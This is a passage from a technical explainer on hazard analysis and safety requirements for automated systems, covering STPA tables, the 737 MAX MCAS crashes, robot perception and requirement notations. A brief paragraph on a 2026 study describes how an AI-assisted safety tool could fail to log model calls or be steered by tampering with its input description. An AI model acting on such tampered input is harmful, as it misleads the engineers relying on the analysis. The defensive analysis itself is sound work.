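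The remaining circumstance is an ordinary stop at a station. None of the three hazards occurs whether the doors open or stay shut, so the train's purpose has to determine the command. Thomas adds a statement, FP, which is true when the system needs the command to do its job. FP ⇒ R requires the controller to open the doors at the platform, and HP ⇒ ¬FP exposes any conflict between purpose and safety. If an operator wanted the doors to start opening just before the train stopped, to save a few seconds at each station, FP and HP would both be true, and one of the two requirements would have to change.

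Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024), in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, make a similar addition, "desired control actions". They automatically generate a model of a controller's behaviour from STPA tables, and find that rules against hazards don't ensure that the system ever does anything useful.

Petzold and von Hanxleden also point out that "not providing the command is hazardous" has two meanings. It can mean that the controller must send the command at every moment while the circumstance lasts, or that it must send it at least once before the circumstance ends. Sending it once is enough for a door that stays open after one command, but not for a brake that releases as soon as the command stops. If the analyst fills in the table without choosing a meaning, the programmer has to guess. Petzold and von Hanxleden choose "at least once", because the stricter reading also rules out commands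 that come late or stop early, which STPA treats separately.

The formulas are also ambiguous in a way that matters for autonomous systems. ¬R literally means "not required", which is weaker than "forbidden". This makes no difference for a door controller that opens the doors only when required to, but a system that chooses among several permitted actions needs an explicit ban.

Such a system also complicates the question about withholding. A delivery robot that doesn't stop for an obstacle still has three other options, and only some of them are dangerous. The analyst has to either say what the robot would do instead or judge each option separately as an action. A conflict is then a circumstance in which every option is hazardous.

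### When both answers are yes

The fire on a moving train is a conflict of this kind. If passengers have no other way out, HP and HNP are both true in the four of the sixteen circumstances that combine a fire with a moving train, whether or not the train is aligned and the doorway is clear. No rule for the doors then satisfies the conditions. Thomas assumes that passengers can walk to the next car, which makes HNP false. In his thesis, he adds that the brakes should come on to shorten the wait.

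This is a reasonable solution, but the judgement about the doors now requires the train to have a passage between cars, and the answer would change for a later model without one. Thomas recorded this assumption in a footnote to the table for opening, but the answer that depends on it is in the table for withholding, where the row for a moving train has only a "no". An engineer who reused only the table for withholding would not see the footnote.

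Thomas found a more serious set of conflicts when he analysed a valve in a nuclear power plant. In a pressurised water reactor, radioactive water carries heat from the reactor to a steam generator, where it boils a separate supply of clean water. The valve is on the pipe that takes the steam away, and it normally stays open. Closing it limits the damage if a tube in the steam generator ruptures, or if the steam pipe or the pipe that brings in water leaks. But closing it also stops the steam from removing heat, so other systems have to cool the reactor.

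Three possible faults, each present or absent, and whether the other cooling is adequate give sixteen circumstances. In the two without a fault, closing the valve is hazardous and leaving it open is not. In the seven with a fault and adequate other cooling, leaving the valve open is hazardous and closing it is not. In the seven with a fault and inadequate other cooling, Thomas rated both actions as hazardous.

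After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas concluded that earlier safety analyses may not have examined those seven circumstances for this valve. The group provisionally chose to leave the valve open if a ruptured tube was the only fault, and to close it in the other six circumstances. Leaving it open cools the reactor but contaminates the clean side. The controllers in existing designs took no account of the other cooling systems and might close the valve after any rupture. Thomas doesn't claim that the group's choices are right, and he asks specialists to review them. His table shows the need to decide whether to close the valve in each circumstance, which is easy to miss if a manual gives each fault its own page.

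Software can find such conflicts, but it can rarely resolve them. If action and inaction lead to different hazards and engineers have ranked those hazards, a program could choose whichever leads to the lesser one. However, Thomas thinks it generally unacceptable to design a system that causes a hazard on purpose, and prefers to change the design. If action and inaction lead to the same hazard, ranking can't help, and he regards the design as flawed.

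### A requirement that contradicts the tables

Thomas's 2012 report contains a contradiction that shows what these conditions are good for. A software tool used his procedure to generate the safety part of a formal specification for the door controller. As Thomas describes the result, the controller must open the doors in any of three cases:

- the train has stopped and is aligned with a platform;
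- the train has stopped and there is an emergency;
- the train has stopped and the doors are closing on a person.

Suppose a train has stopped short of the platform, with no emergency and a person in the doorway. The rule about closing on a person applies, so R is true. But Thomas's table for opening lists opening the doors of a stopped, misaligned train as hazardous when there is no emergency, so HP is also true. The specification therefore violates the condition HP ⇒ ¬R.

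The rule about closing on a person matters only in this circumstance, because at a platform or in an emergency one of the other two rules already opens the doors. The table for withholding supports the rule only for a train at a platform, so the most likely explanation is that somebody left the words "at a platform" out of either the specification or the description of it.

An engineer who knew nothing about trains could find this mismatch by checking every requirement against every row. Deciding what the doors should do is harder. By the listed hazards alone, the circumstance is a conflict, because opening the doors away from a platform is a hazard and so is leaving them closed on a person. The check for conflicts doesn't reveal it, because Thomas had already answered "no" for withholding, in a merged row where the doorway supposedly made no difference.

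In his thesis, he gives the circumstance its own row. He suggests it could arise if a train pulls out after a door has closed on a passenger or their belongings. He decides that the doors should stay closed, so that the passenger doesn't fall out before help arrives, and that the system should alert the crew. The answer is the same as before, but a reviewer can now see the reason and disagree with it.

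A reviewer might well ask the same question about the merged row for a moving train, which includes a train dragging someone whose coat is caught in the door. Opening the door might free that person or let someone else fall onto the track. As with the fire, the best remedy is probably outside the door controller, in brakes that come on when a door has closed on something.

### How STPA compares with other methods

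Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with traditional methods, STPA found all the causes of accidents that those methods found and many more, while using far less time and far fewer resources. They also report that in some comparisons the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA led them to the cause. The handbook deliberately omits references and directs readers to a collection of workshop presentations, so it is hard to judge how fair the comparisons were. Both writers also helped develop the method.

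An experiment at the University of Stuttgart supports the claim about results but not the one about cost. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA with fault trees and with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts ask how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. The researchers trained 21 undergraduate and graduate students in the techniques, then had them look for the safety requirements of a piece of software. STPA was the most effective, followed by FMEA and then fault trees. STPA also took the most time, and the other two took about equally long. The researchers concluded that the older techniques seemed more efficient.

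Twenty-one students are a small sample, and the researchers wanted to repeat the work with safety experts in industry. STPA also took longer, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the method and how much from the extra time. A slower analysis may still save money if it prevents an expensive redesign, which is one of the handbook's arguments. But the students' times count against the claim that the analysis itself is quicker. Together with the mining workshops, where no method was enough alone, the student study suggests that STPA is worth adding to an ordinary hazard analysis if the developers have the time.

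### Reducing the work

The most obvious objection to context tables is the number of judgements they require. Thomas acknowledges that going through every combination is a brute-force approach, and in his thesis he offers several ways to reduce the work besides merging rows.

The simplest way to limit the number of circumstances is to keep the variables abstract, so that "emergency" stands for fire, smoke, toxic gas or anything else that means people have to get out. Continuous quantities need only the values that affect the answer. When deciding whether to open a train's doors, for example, it matters only whether the train's speed is zero. The values must still cover every possibility, so "open" and "closed" are not enough to describe a door that can be half open.

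For larger tables, Thomas has engineers write rules and lets software fill in the answers. In the nuclear example, one rule could be that closing the valve risks overheating the reactor whenever the other cooling is inadequate, and the software would apply it to all eight such rows. The software can also report rows that no rule covers and rows where rules conflict. Thomas says a few rules have been enough to fill tables with hundreds of rows. This greatly reduces the work, but a mistake in one rule affects every row it covers.

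A more recent way to save time is to use language models, which can write a plausible hazard analysis from a description of a system. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes a trial on a system in which data scientists modify language models that call other software. The researchers had language models work through a checklist of possible failures for each command: absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. They found the models effective at exploring problems systematically, and left it to practitioners to review the results and decide what to change. This finding comes from a worked example that did not measure how much the models missed.

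Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, went further and built free software in which language models complete parts of the analysis. They tested it on real STPA analyses by engineers and researchers, and report high accuracy and savings in time and effort. These results are encouraging for routine work, but if accuracy means agreement with the human analysis, a model can score well while missing everything the humans missed.

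The drafting tool can also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools, treating the language model, the software that validates its output and the engineer on call as controllers. It found that such a tool might fail to log a call to the model, attribute two parts of one analysis to different versions of the model without telling anyone, or email a report with unresolved errors. Someone could also steer the whole analysis by tampering with the description of the system. Each of these leads to a requirement for the tool, as with the train doors.

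Ordinary software can list the combinations of actions and circumstances, so developers would mainly use a language model to decide which ones are hazardous. If the model wrongly rates an action as hazardous, somebody will probably complain about the needless ban or false conflict that results. An action wrongly rated as harmless is harder to notice, because the only effect is a missing requirement. Reviewers of a machine-written table should therefore spend most of their time on the rows marked "no" (not hazardous).

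### Different analysts and missing hazards

Human analysts make the same kinds of mistake, and two analysts may fill in the same table differently. Thomas's main safeguard is to have them write down the reason for each answer, including each "not hazardous", so that others can challenge it. Software helps with clerical errors. In his table for leaving the nuclear valve open, the ninth row repeats the conditions of the first, so the circumstance with no fault and inadequate cooling is missing. A program that generated the rows would not have skipped it, although the answer would have been "no" anyway.

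Judging commands may depend less on the individual analyst than the next stage of STPA does, in which analysts work out why a controller would give an unsafe command. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, reports that users found the tables worked well but the later stage felt ad hoc. He responded with stricter rules for that stage, which he says make the results more consistent between analysts but take longer to teach. He lists fourteen applications between 2016 and 2024, and reports that in every one the new rules uncovered critical scenarios that people had overlooked. Six of the fourteen are MIT theses, and a second look at any system is likely to find something new, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison in which two groups start afresh.

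The analyst judges every action against the list of hazards, so careful judgment cannot make up for a hazard that is missing from it. Even a small change of wording can leave one out. Thomas's 2012 hazards left out the train's motion. In his thesis he added it by rewording one hazard as the doors opening when the train is "moving or not in a station", but the new wording leaves out alignment with the platform. If a train stops in a station with its last doors beyond the end of the platform, opening them no longer matches any hazard on the list, although Thomas still rates it as hazardous.

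Leveson and Thomas address this by requiring analysts to link every unsafe command to a hazard and, if no hazard fits, to consider adding one or rewording the list. An analyst would find that no hazard in the new wording covers the misaligned train, and would have to put alignment back. This works because the tables have a column for alignment, which prompts the analyst to consider it, but they have no column for which side of the train the platform is on. Thomas kept the example simple on purpose, but a controller that met every requirement derived from it could stop at a platform and open the doors onto the opposite track.

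## Allowing for a system that misreads its circumstances

A rule such as "Stop if there is an object in the path" refers to the *real state* of the surroundings, but a robot that follows the rule can act only on its *belief state*, meaning how it takes the surroundings to be. Rakow points out that an autonomous system has no access to the truth, so even what its designers call its knowledge is a set of firm beliefs.

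Simpler machines have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pinto, 2023) describes a traditional controller as estimating a few physical quantities with accurate models and turning the estimate into a command. An autonomous system must turn raw sensor readings into a judgement such as "that is a pedestrian", often with a model learned from data, so it has much more room for error. An AI agent that mistakes a live system for a test makes the same kind of error.

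### Sixteen cases for one robot

Hawkins and colleagues include belief in their analysis of decisions. For the office robot that may meet an object, they combine two real states, two belief states and the four options listed earlier, giving sixteen cases. They publish an extract of nine. The outcomes for the other seven, marked "inferred", come from extending their reasoning.

| Case | Object in path? | Robot's belief | Option | Outcome | Source |
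|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Object | Continue at same speed | Collision | Guidance |
| 2 | Yes | Object | Continue more slowly | Less severe collision | Guidance |
| 3 | Yes | Object | Change path | Safe | Guidance |
| 4 | Yes | Object | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction | Guidance |
| 5 | Yes | No object | Continue at same speed | Collision | Guidance |
| 6 | Yes | No object | Continue more slowly | Less severe collision | Guidance |
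| 7 | Yes | No object | Change path | Not possible | Guidance |
| 8 | Yes | No object | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction | Guidance |
| 9 | No | No object | Continue at same speed | Safe | Guidance |
| 10 | No | No object | Continue more slowly | Safe, but slower | Inferred |
| 11 | No | No object | Change path | Not possible | Inferred |
| 12 | No | No object | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction | Inferred |
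| 13 | No | Object | Continue at same speed | Safe by luck | Inferred |
| 14 | No | Object | Continue more slowly | Safe, but slower | Inferred |
| 15 | No | Object | Change path | Safe if the new path is clear | Inferred |
| 16 | No | Object | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction | Inferred |

In case 16 the robot stops for an object that isn't there. It can't hit anything, but it can block a corridor. A person in the way will eventually move, but a phantom caused by a smear on the lens stays until someone cleans the lens, so the robot might wait for hours. The self-driving car at the roundabout can also stop for a cyclist who isn't there. That risks a rear-end collision, which Hawkins and colleagues expect to do less harm than hitting a real cyclist.

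A tester who records only outcomes would miss case 13, because nothing bad happens. The robot detects an object that isn't there and then drives straight at it, so the two faults cancel out. The next object may be real, and driving at it would be case 1.

The guidance rules out case 7, presumably because the robot has no reason to steer round something it hasn't detected, and case 11 follows from that. But the robot could turn off for another reason, just as it must have had another reason to stop in case 8.

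Cases 1 and 5 are equally dangerous because the object is really there, whether or not the robot has detected it. Hawkins and colleagues therefore define a hazardous scenario by what the system is doing, the state of its environment and its decision. They leave out the belief state because they regard beliefs as "merely hypothesised causes of a failure". One scenario, in which the robot keeps its speed and direction with an object in its path, then covers the failure whether the cause is a dirty camera, a dark corridor or a bad planning rule. If the developers later discover another cause, the list of hazardous scenarios doesn't change.

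The definition keeps the list short, but the system's belief still affects what happens next. Cases 2 and 6 have the same outcome only because the table judges one decision at a time. A robot that slows down because it has detected a chair will probably stop before it reaches the chair, while a robot that slows down for another reason probably won't. The developers also need to know the belief state to decide what to repair, which is the decision rule in case 1 and detection in case 5.

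### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after a false reading led software to take an action designed for a different circumstance. The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and Boeing's tests suggested that they would affect its handling at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wings stall and lose lift. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the first crash, explains that MCAS was meant to act only in manual flight with the flaps up and a high angle of attack.

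The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS, an automated flight-control system, used only one on any flight. On 28 October 2018 an engineer fitted a repaired left sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. It read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because the repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. On the next morning's flight, MCAS took its readings from that sensor and began pushing the nose down once the flaps were up.

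The pilots could stop each push with the electric trim switches on their control columns, but doing so reset MCAS, which acted again after five seconds because the reading was still high. The captain kept control by moving the stabiliser back each time. When the first officer took over, his corrections were too small, and the pull needed on the column rose above 100 pounds, against a regulatory limit of 75. The aircraft hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, a notice from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau.

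Pulling back on the column of a 737 normally interrupts a nose-down movement of the stabiliser. Boeing had also disabled this safeguard while MCAS was active, because MCAS has to push the nose down against the pilot's pull when the angle of attack really is high. When the reading was false, pilots therefore lost their most natural way of stopping MCAS. Like the auto-restow circuit on Lauda Air 004, the design was safe only if the assumption behind it was true.

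Boeing had considered false activation of MCAS, but rated it "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". It followed guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. KNKT found several weaknesses in the assessment:

- Boeing tested a false stabiliser movement of 0.6 degrees in the simulator, but not the 2.5 degrees that the final design allowed at low speed. Two uncorrected pushes of that size were enough to reach the stabiliser's nose-down limit.
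- It never simulated a false sensor reading, with all the other warnings that such a reading sets off.
- Its engineers and test pilots judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would fully correct each push.

The captain pulled back in less than two seconds, but he used the trim switches only after the stabiliser had been moving for ten seconds. The previous evening, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely, with a third pilot in the cockpit to help. Even they needed three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem, and then they cut off power to the stabiliser's motor. Under STPA's worst-case rule, the analysts could not have relied on pilots to correct the fault promptly and completely.

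On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board (SKYbrary, *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*). According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) found that a broken sensor falsely indicated that the nose was too high, and that MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. According to Flightradar24, a flight-tracking service, the Ethiopian report doesn't address the crew's actions, so KNKT's report is the better source on how pilots respond to a false activation.

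Boeing's statement on the Lion Air report describes three changes to MCAS: it now acts only if both sensors agree, it acts only once in response to a false reading, and the pilots can always overpower it with the control column. The first change makes MCAS less likely to misread the angle of attack, and the other two limit the damage if it does. However, one failed sensor now disables MCAS even if the angle of attack really is high. Boeing evidently considered this a smaller risk than MCAS acting on a false reading.

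### Requirements on perception

A perception error matters if it leads the system to choose an action that is worse in the real state. Mistaking a box for a chair is harmless if the robot would stop for either, but mistaking a child for a box matters wherever the rules require more care around children. Developers can use the table to check what each possible confusion would lead to. For the robot, missing an object can lead to a collision, and detecting an object that isn't there can lead to an obstruction. The robot needs a separate limit for each error, and the limit on missed objects should be much stricter.

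In aviation, the permitted frequency of a failure depends on its severity. KNKT gives the limit as one in 100,000 flight hours for a failure with a major effect and one in 10 million for a hazardous one. It estimated that the 737 MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours before the accident, which, with two sensors on each aircraft, makes one failure in a million sensor hours. A single failure is weak evidence, but Boeing's longer record for the 737 includes 25 false or unexplained stall warnings, mostly from faulty sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours, or about one in 10 million. Both estimates are well within the limit for a major failure. For a hazardous failure, the first is ten times too high and the second is right at the limit. Whether one sensor was acceptable therefore depended on how severe Boeing rated the failure.

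The developers of a robot can work out how often it may miss an object from how many collisions they are prepared to accept. Suppose it meets 20 objects an hour, every missed object leads to a collision, and they accept one collision in 10,000 hours. The robot will meet 200,000 objects in that time, so it may miss only one. The developers can measure phantoms per check of the robot's path, because there is no real object to count. If the robot checks its path ten times a second and they accept one needless stop an hour, only one check in 36,000 may produce a phantom.

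A single sensor will probably miss more than one object in 200,000. The usual remedy, according to Pinto, is to install two or three sensors and a voting scheme that decides which measurement to trust. If two sensors each miss one object in 450 and fail independently, both will miss the same object about once in 200,000. But sensors rarely fail independently. Darkness can stop two cameras from working at once, and several laser scanners can miss the same glass door. Using different designs makes it less likely that one flaw will affect every component. Pinto gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose flight controls run on different processors with different programming languages and compilers.

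The voting rule must also guard against the more serious error. A robot should stop if either sensor detects an object, which reduces missed objects but increases false detections. MCAS, by contrast, now needs both sensors to agree before it activates. A requirement for "redundant sensors" would not specify which rule the programmer should use.

### Acting when unsure

Sometimes the system can't determine what state it is in and still has to act. Rakow gives the example of a car that can't determine whether the road ahead is slippery. It has to keep driving for the moment, because it can't stop instantly and shouldn't try. "Unknown" is therefore a third belief state, and the rules need to specify an action for it. This increases the robot's cases from 16 to 24.

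Hawkins and colleagues suggest reducing what the system may do when it has less information. If a driverless shuttle loses its long-range sensors, it can take its passengers to a safe place at low speed, using only its short-range sensors. If an insulin pump loses its connection to the patient's records, the developers may forbid it to change the dose until the connection returns or a health professional intervenes. The shuttle's rule is safer because a slower vehicle has more time to react. An unchanged dose can also do harm, so the pump needs an alarm or a time limit.

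These rules work for faults that the equipment can detect, but a plausible false reading is harder to deal with. The 737 MAX's computers monitored the electrical circuits in each sensor, but the misaligned sensor was sending a valid signal. Comparing the two sensors would have exposed the error. Boeing had specified a warning to pilots for when the sensors differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. By mistake, the software showed the warning only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air, like about four-fifths of airlines, had not chosen.

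If the system can estimate the chance that an object is there, its developers can calculate when it should stop. The following figures are only an illustration. A needless stop costs 1, a collision costs 1,000, and stopping always prevents the collision. If *p* is the chance of an object, the average cost of continuing is 1,000*p* and the average cost of stopping is 1 − *p*, since a stop is needless only if there is no object. The robot should stop when

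1,000*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/1,001,

which is about 0.1 per cent. At that threshold, roughly a thousand stops prevent one collision, so a robot that hardly ever finds anything in its way may still be working as intended. If stopping prevents only half the collisions, the threshold rises to about 0.2 per cent.

The threshold rises much more if stopping is itself dangerous. Suppose another vehicle is close behind the car, and any sudden stop has a one-in-ten chance of causing a rear-end collision with a loss of 500. This adds 50 to the average loss from stopping, whether or not there is an object ahead. The car should now stop only when 1,000*p* > 50 + (1 − *p*), which means that *p* must exceed 51/1,001, or about 5.1 per cent, 51 times the previous threshold.

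Under this calculation, the car would drive on at full speed despite a 3 per cent chance that somebody is in the road. Few people would accept that, and the fault is that the calculation allows only two options. Suppose slowing gently adds a loss of 1 but reduces the loss from a collision to 200. At 3 per cent, the average loss is 30 for continuing, about 51 for stopping and 7 for slowing down. A rule for uncertain cases should therefore usually include a milder action, which also gives the sensors more time.

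The calculation depends on someone's judgement about people's safety and convenience, here that a collision is a thousand times as bad as a needless stop. It also depends on estimates of *p* that are accurate at very low values. Checking them takes a lot of data, because if the software's estimates of 0.1 per cent are right, testers would find only about ten objects in 10,000 such cases. If the software underestimates *p*, the robot will drive on in cases where the same rule, given the true chance, would have stopped it.

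### Rules about the world or about the readings

Developers can write a rule about the real state, such as "Stop when a person is in the path", or about what the system can observe, such as "Stop when the detector reports a person". The SACE guidance contains both approaches. Hawkins and colleagues define hazardous scenarios by the real state and want top-level safety requirements to describe behaviour visible from outside the system. But they also recommend a template for requirements that apply when, and only when, the system detects an event at its boundary.

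Their sample requirement for a moving robot to sound a warning "when a person is present" can therefore mean two things. A robot that fails to detect someone and stays silent has broken the rule as worded, but not if the rule applies only to people the robot detects.

A rule about observations is easier to program and test. An engineer can prove that the software follows it, or check the records of what the sensors reported and what the system did. But a system can obey such a rule perfectly and still cause an accident. KNKT describes MCAS as becoming active when the angle of attack received by the computer exceeded a threshold. On the Lion Air flight the received angle did exceed it, so MCAS followed its rule, although it should not have acted under a rule about the real angle.

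A rule about the real state of the world covers what people care about, and it stays the same if the developers replace a camera with a laser scanner. But no system with imperfect sensors can guarantee that it will follow such a rule. The system's own records can't show whether it did, because they contain only its beliefs. Testers need independent evidence, such as a ceiling camera or a test track where they have placed every object themselves. A strict rule can also make a sensible decision look like a violation. For example, if a robot is allowed to stop only when a person is present, stopping because of a 1 per cent chance of a person will usually break the rule.

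Rakow keeps the two apart by using one model for the real world and another for the system's beliefs. The system chooses its actions on the basis of its beliefs, but those actions succeed or fail in the real world. Developers can do something similar by writing three linked requirements. For the robot in the earlier illustrations, they might be:

1. The robot collides with an object no more than once in 10,000 hours.
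2. The robot stops whenever it estimates the chance of an object in its path at more than 0.1 per cent.
3. When an object is in its path, the robot's estimate exceeds 0.1 per cent, early enough for it to stop, in all but one of 200,000 cases.

If the robot meets no more than 20 objects an hour and its brakes work, the second and third requirements together ensure the first. Programmers can check the second from the software and its records, while testers check the third with objects whose positions they know. The third requirement adds most of the extra work. Testing it may take hundreds of thousands of trials, and the results hold only in similar conditions. York's delivery robots had trouble detecting some objects in poor light, so a figure measured in a bright corridor would be a poor guide to performance in a dark one. But without the third requirement, a developer could meet the second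 with a robot whose estimate never rose above zero.

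## Writing the rules with their exceptions and priorities

A context table can have hundreds of rows, which is too many for a doctor or a programmer to work from directly. Developers therefore turn the rows into rules that people can review and software can check. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, did this for insulin pumps that set their own dose. They combined ranges of glucose and of active insulin (earlier doses still at work in the body) with four actions: raise, lower, stop or keep the dose. Their analysis produced twelve rules, two of which concern stopping:

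- If glucose is above its target and little insulin is active, the pump must not stop the insulin.
- If glucose is below a danger threshold, the pump must stop the insulin.

The ban comes from a row where giving the command is hazardous, and the duty comes from a row where withholding it is hazardous. If glucose is between the danger threshold and the target, neither rule applies and the pump follows its ordinary dosing program.

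The rule for a real pump needs more detail. *Improved Low-Glucose Predictive Alerts Based on Sustained Hypoglycemia* describes the t:slim X2 pump, which stops the steady background supply of insulin if glucose falls below 70 mg/dL or if the pump predicts a fall below 80 within 30 minutes. The insulin can stay off for five minutes to two hours, and "will then resume as soon as glucose values begin to rise". That wording leaves it unclear whether the pump restarts after two hours if glucose is still falling, or waits for a rise. *Severe Hypoglycemia* describes similar systems that restart insulin at the programmed rate after two hours at most.

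The examples below use a simplified rule: stop the insulin when glucose is below 70, and restart it when glucose begins to rise or after two hours, whichever comes first.

### Sentence templates

The simplest notation is ordinary English with a fixed sentence structure. Alistair Mavin and colleagues at Rolls-Royce published the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS) in 2009, after working through airworthiness regulations for jet engine controls. Each of its keywords introduces one kind of condition, and a requirement without a keyword always applies.

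| Keyword | What it introduces | Example for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| When | An event | When glucose falls below 70 mg/dL, the pump shall stop the insulin. |
| While | A state that lasts | While the insulin is off, the pump shall display a warning. |
| If … then | An unwanted event | If the sensor signal has been missing for 20 minutes, then the pump shall return to its programmed rate. |
| Where | An optional feature | Where the pump can predict glucose, it shall stop the insulin when it predicts a fall below 80 mg/dL within 30 minutes. |

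A nurse can review these sentences without any training, and the keywords make the writer decide whether a condition is an event or a lasting state. But each sentence stands alone, so a reader can easily miss how two of them interact. The rule for a missing signal is based on *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, which describes the same pump with different control software. Suppose glucose falls to 65, the pump stops the insulin, and the sensor then loses its connection. After 20 minutes the pump restarts the insulin, although its last reading was dangerously low. The designers may well have intended this, because a pump without readings can't determine when to restart, and stopping insulin for too long is also harmful. The EARS sentences don't show whether anyone considered the combination.

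NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) adds exact meanings to the template. Its users write in a restricted English called FRETISH, and the tool translates each sentence into mathematical logic. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) lists six fields: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", timing and response. The pump rule could read "When glucose < 70 the pump shall within 5 minutes satisfy insulin_off". This rule has no scope, so it applies in every mode of operation.

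In FRET, "when" triggers the response at the moment the condition becomes true, and "whenever" triggers it at every moment the condition holds (*Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, 2025). If glucose stays at 65 for three hours, the "when" version creates a single duty to stop the insulin, so the pump may restart after two hours. The "whenever" version keeps renewing the duty, so any restart that lasts more than five minutes breaks it. FRET also accepts "where" and "if" as synonyms for "when", but EARS gives all three different meanings, so a sentence copied unchanged from EARS into FRET can become a different requirement.

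The same 2025 work adds an optional field for probability, such as "with probability > 0.99". A developer can use it for perception requirements like the robot's, because no sensor succeeds every time.

In one set of 42 FRET requirements described in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), 38 had no scope. Leaving the scope blank is fine if the rules apply in every mode, but the Control-IQ software has different glucose targets for sleep and exercise, and a blank field doesn't show whether the writer thought about them. FRET also lets users file one requirement under another, but *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) points out that this link is purely organisational. If a developer files "restart after two hours" under the rule for stopping, FRET treats it as a separate requirement. To make it an exception, the developer has to write it into the condition of the stopping rule.

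Engineers seem to like the notation, though the evidence here is the opinion of one industrial partner that took part in a project on an aircraft engine controller. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) reports that the partner found the FRETISH requirements "much more clear" than the originals and thought the tool useful because it made people consider what each requirement meant. The partner also wanted to specify timing inside a condition. *Monitoring ROS2* contains such a condition, which must persist before it triggers a response. For a pump that takes a reading every five minutes, a rule that requires two low readings in a row would ignore a single false one, but it would also delay stopping the insulin by five minutes when glucose really is low.

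### Tables and temporal logic

In the late 1970s, Kathryn Heninger, David Parnas and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory rewrote the requirements for the flight software of the A-7 attack aircraft. Their approach became known as Software Cost Reduction (SCR). Its tables have a row for each *mode*, a named state that summarises what has happened so far, and a column for each possible output. The cells contain the conditions that lead to that output. The pump rule could look like this:

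| Mode | Insulin off if | Insulin at programmed rate if |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering | Glucose is below 70 and not rising | Glucose is 70 or above, or rising |
| Stopped for less than two hours | Glucose is not rising | Glucose is rising |
| Restarted after two hours | Never | Always |
| No signal for 20 minutes | Never | Always |

The conditions in each row must cover every case without overlapping, which a reader can check row by row. Writing the table also raises questions that the sentences leave open. Without the row "Restarted after two hours", the pump would return to "Delivering" with glucose still low and immediately stop the insulin again, so the two-hour limit would have no effect. With that row, the writer has to decide when the mode ends, perhaps once glucose is back above 70. SCR uses a second table for changes of mode. The weakness of this notation is that it records outputs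 without reasons, so a reviewer can see that the pump restarts after two hours but not which harm the limit prevents.

Temporal logic is the most exact of these notations. It adds symbols for time to the "and", "not" and "if … then" of ordinary logic. The sign □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", and a time limit can follow either sign. With times in minutes, three versions of the pump's requirements are:

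- □(low → off): whenever glucose is low, the insulin is off.
- □(low → ◇[0,5] off): whenever glucose is low, the insulin is off at some moment in the next five minutes.
- □ ◇[0,120] on: at any moment, the insulin will be on at some point in the next two hours.

Zhou and colleagues use the strict form, □(low → off), for the duty to stop. If glucose stays low for three hours, this rule conflicts with the two-hour limit, and software can detect such conflicts. A pump could satisfy the version with five minutes' grace by switching off for one second in every five minutes, and the two-hour limit by restarting for one second every two hours. A formula's exact meaning may therefore differ from what its writer intended.

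Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues explain in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) that Linear Temporal Logic, the most common temporal logic, can't express that something is always *possible*. A developer who wants the wearer always to be able to restart the insulin by hand needs another logic, such as Computation Tree Logic, which describes all the ways events could unfold. Sogokon and colleagues also note that practitioners find formal logic counter-intuitive and that most of industry still uses carefully worded prose. It therefore makes sense for people to review a sentence or table and for software to produce the formula, as FRET does.

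### Rules with exceptions

The two-hour limit is an exception to the rule for stopping the insulin. Philosophers and lawyers call a rule *defeasible* if it holds unless a stated exception applies. The SLEEC notation, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules, is built around such exceptions. According to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), SLEEC rules govern how a system responds to the conditions it meets and don't set its overall goals.

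*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) analyses a rule for a robot in a nursing home. When the user asks it to open the curtains, the robot should open them. If the user is undressed, it should instead keep them closed and explain why, unless the user is also highly distressed, in which case it should open them. This last clause is an exception to an exception, and a reviewer who stops reading before it will wrongly conclude that the curtains should stay closed for a user who is both undressed and highly distressed.

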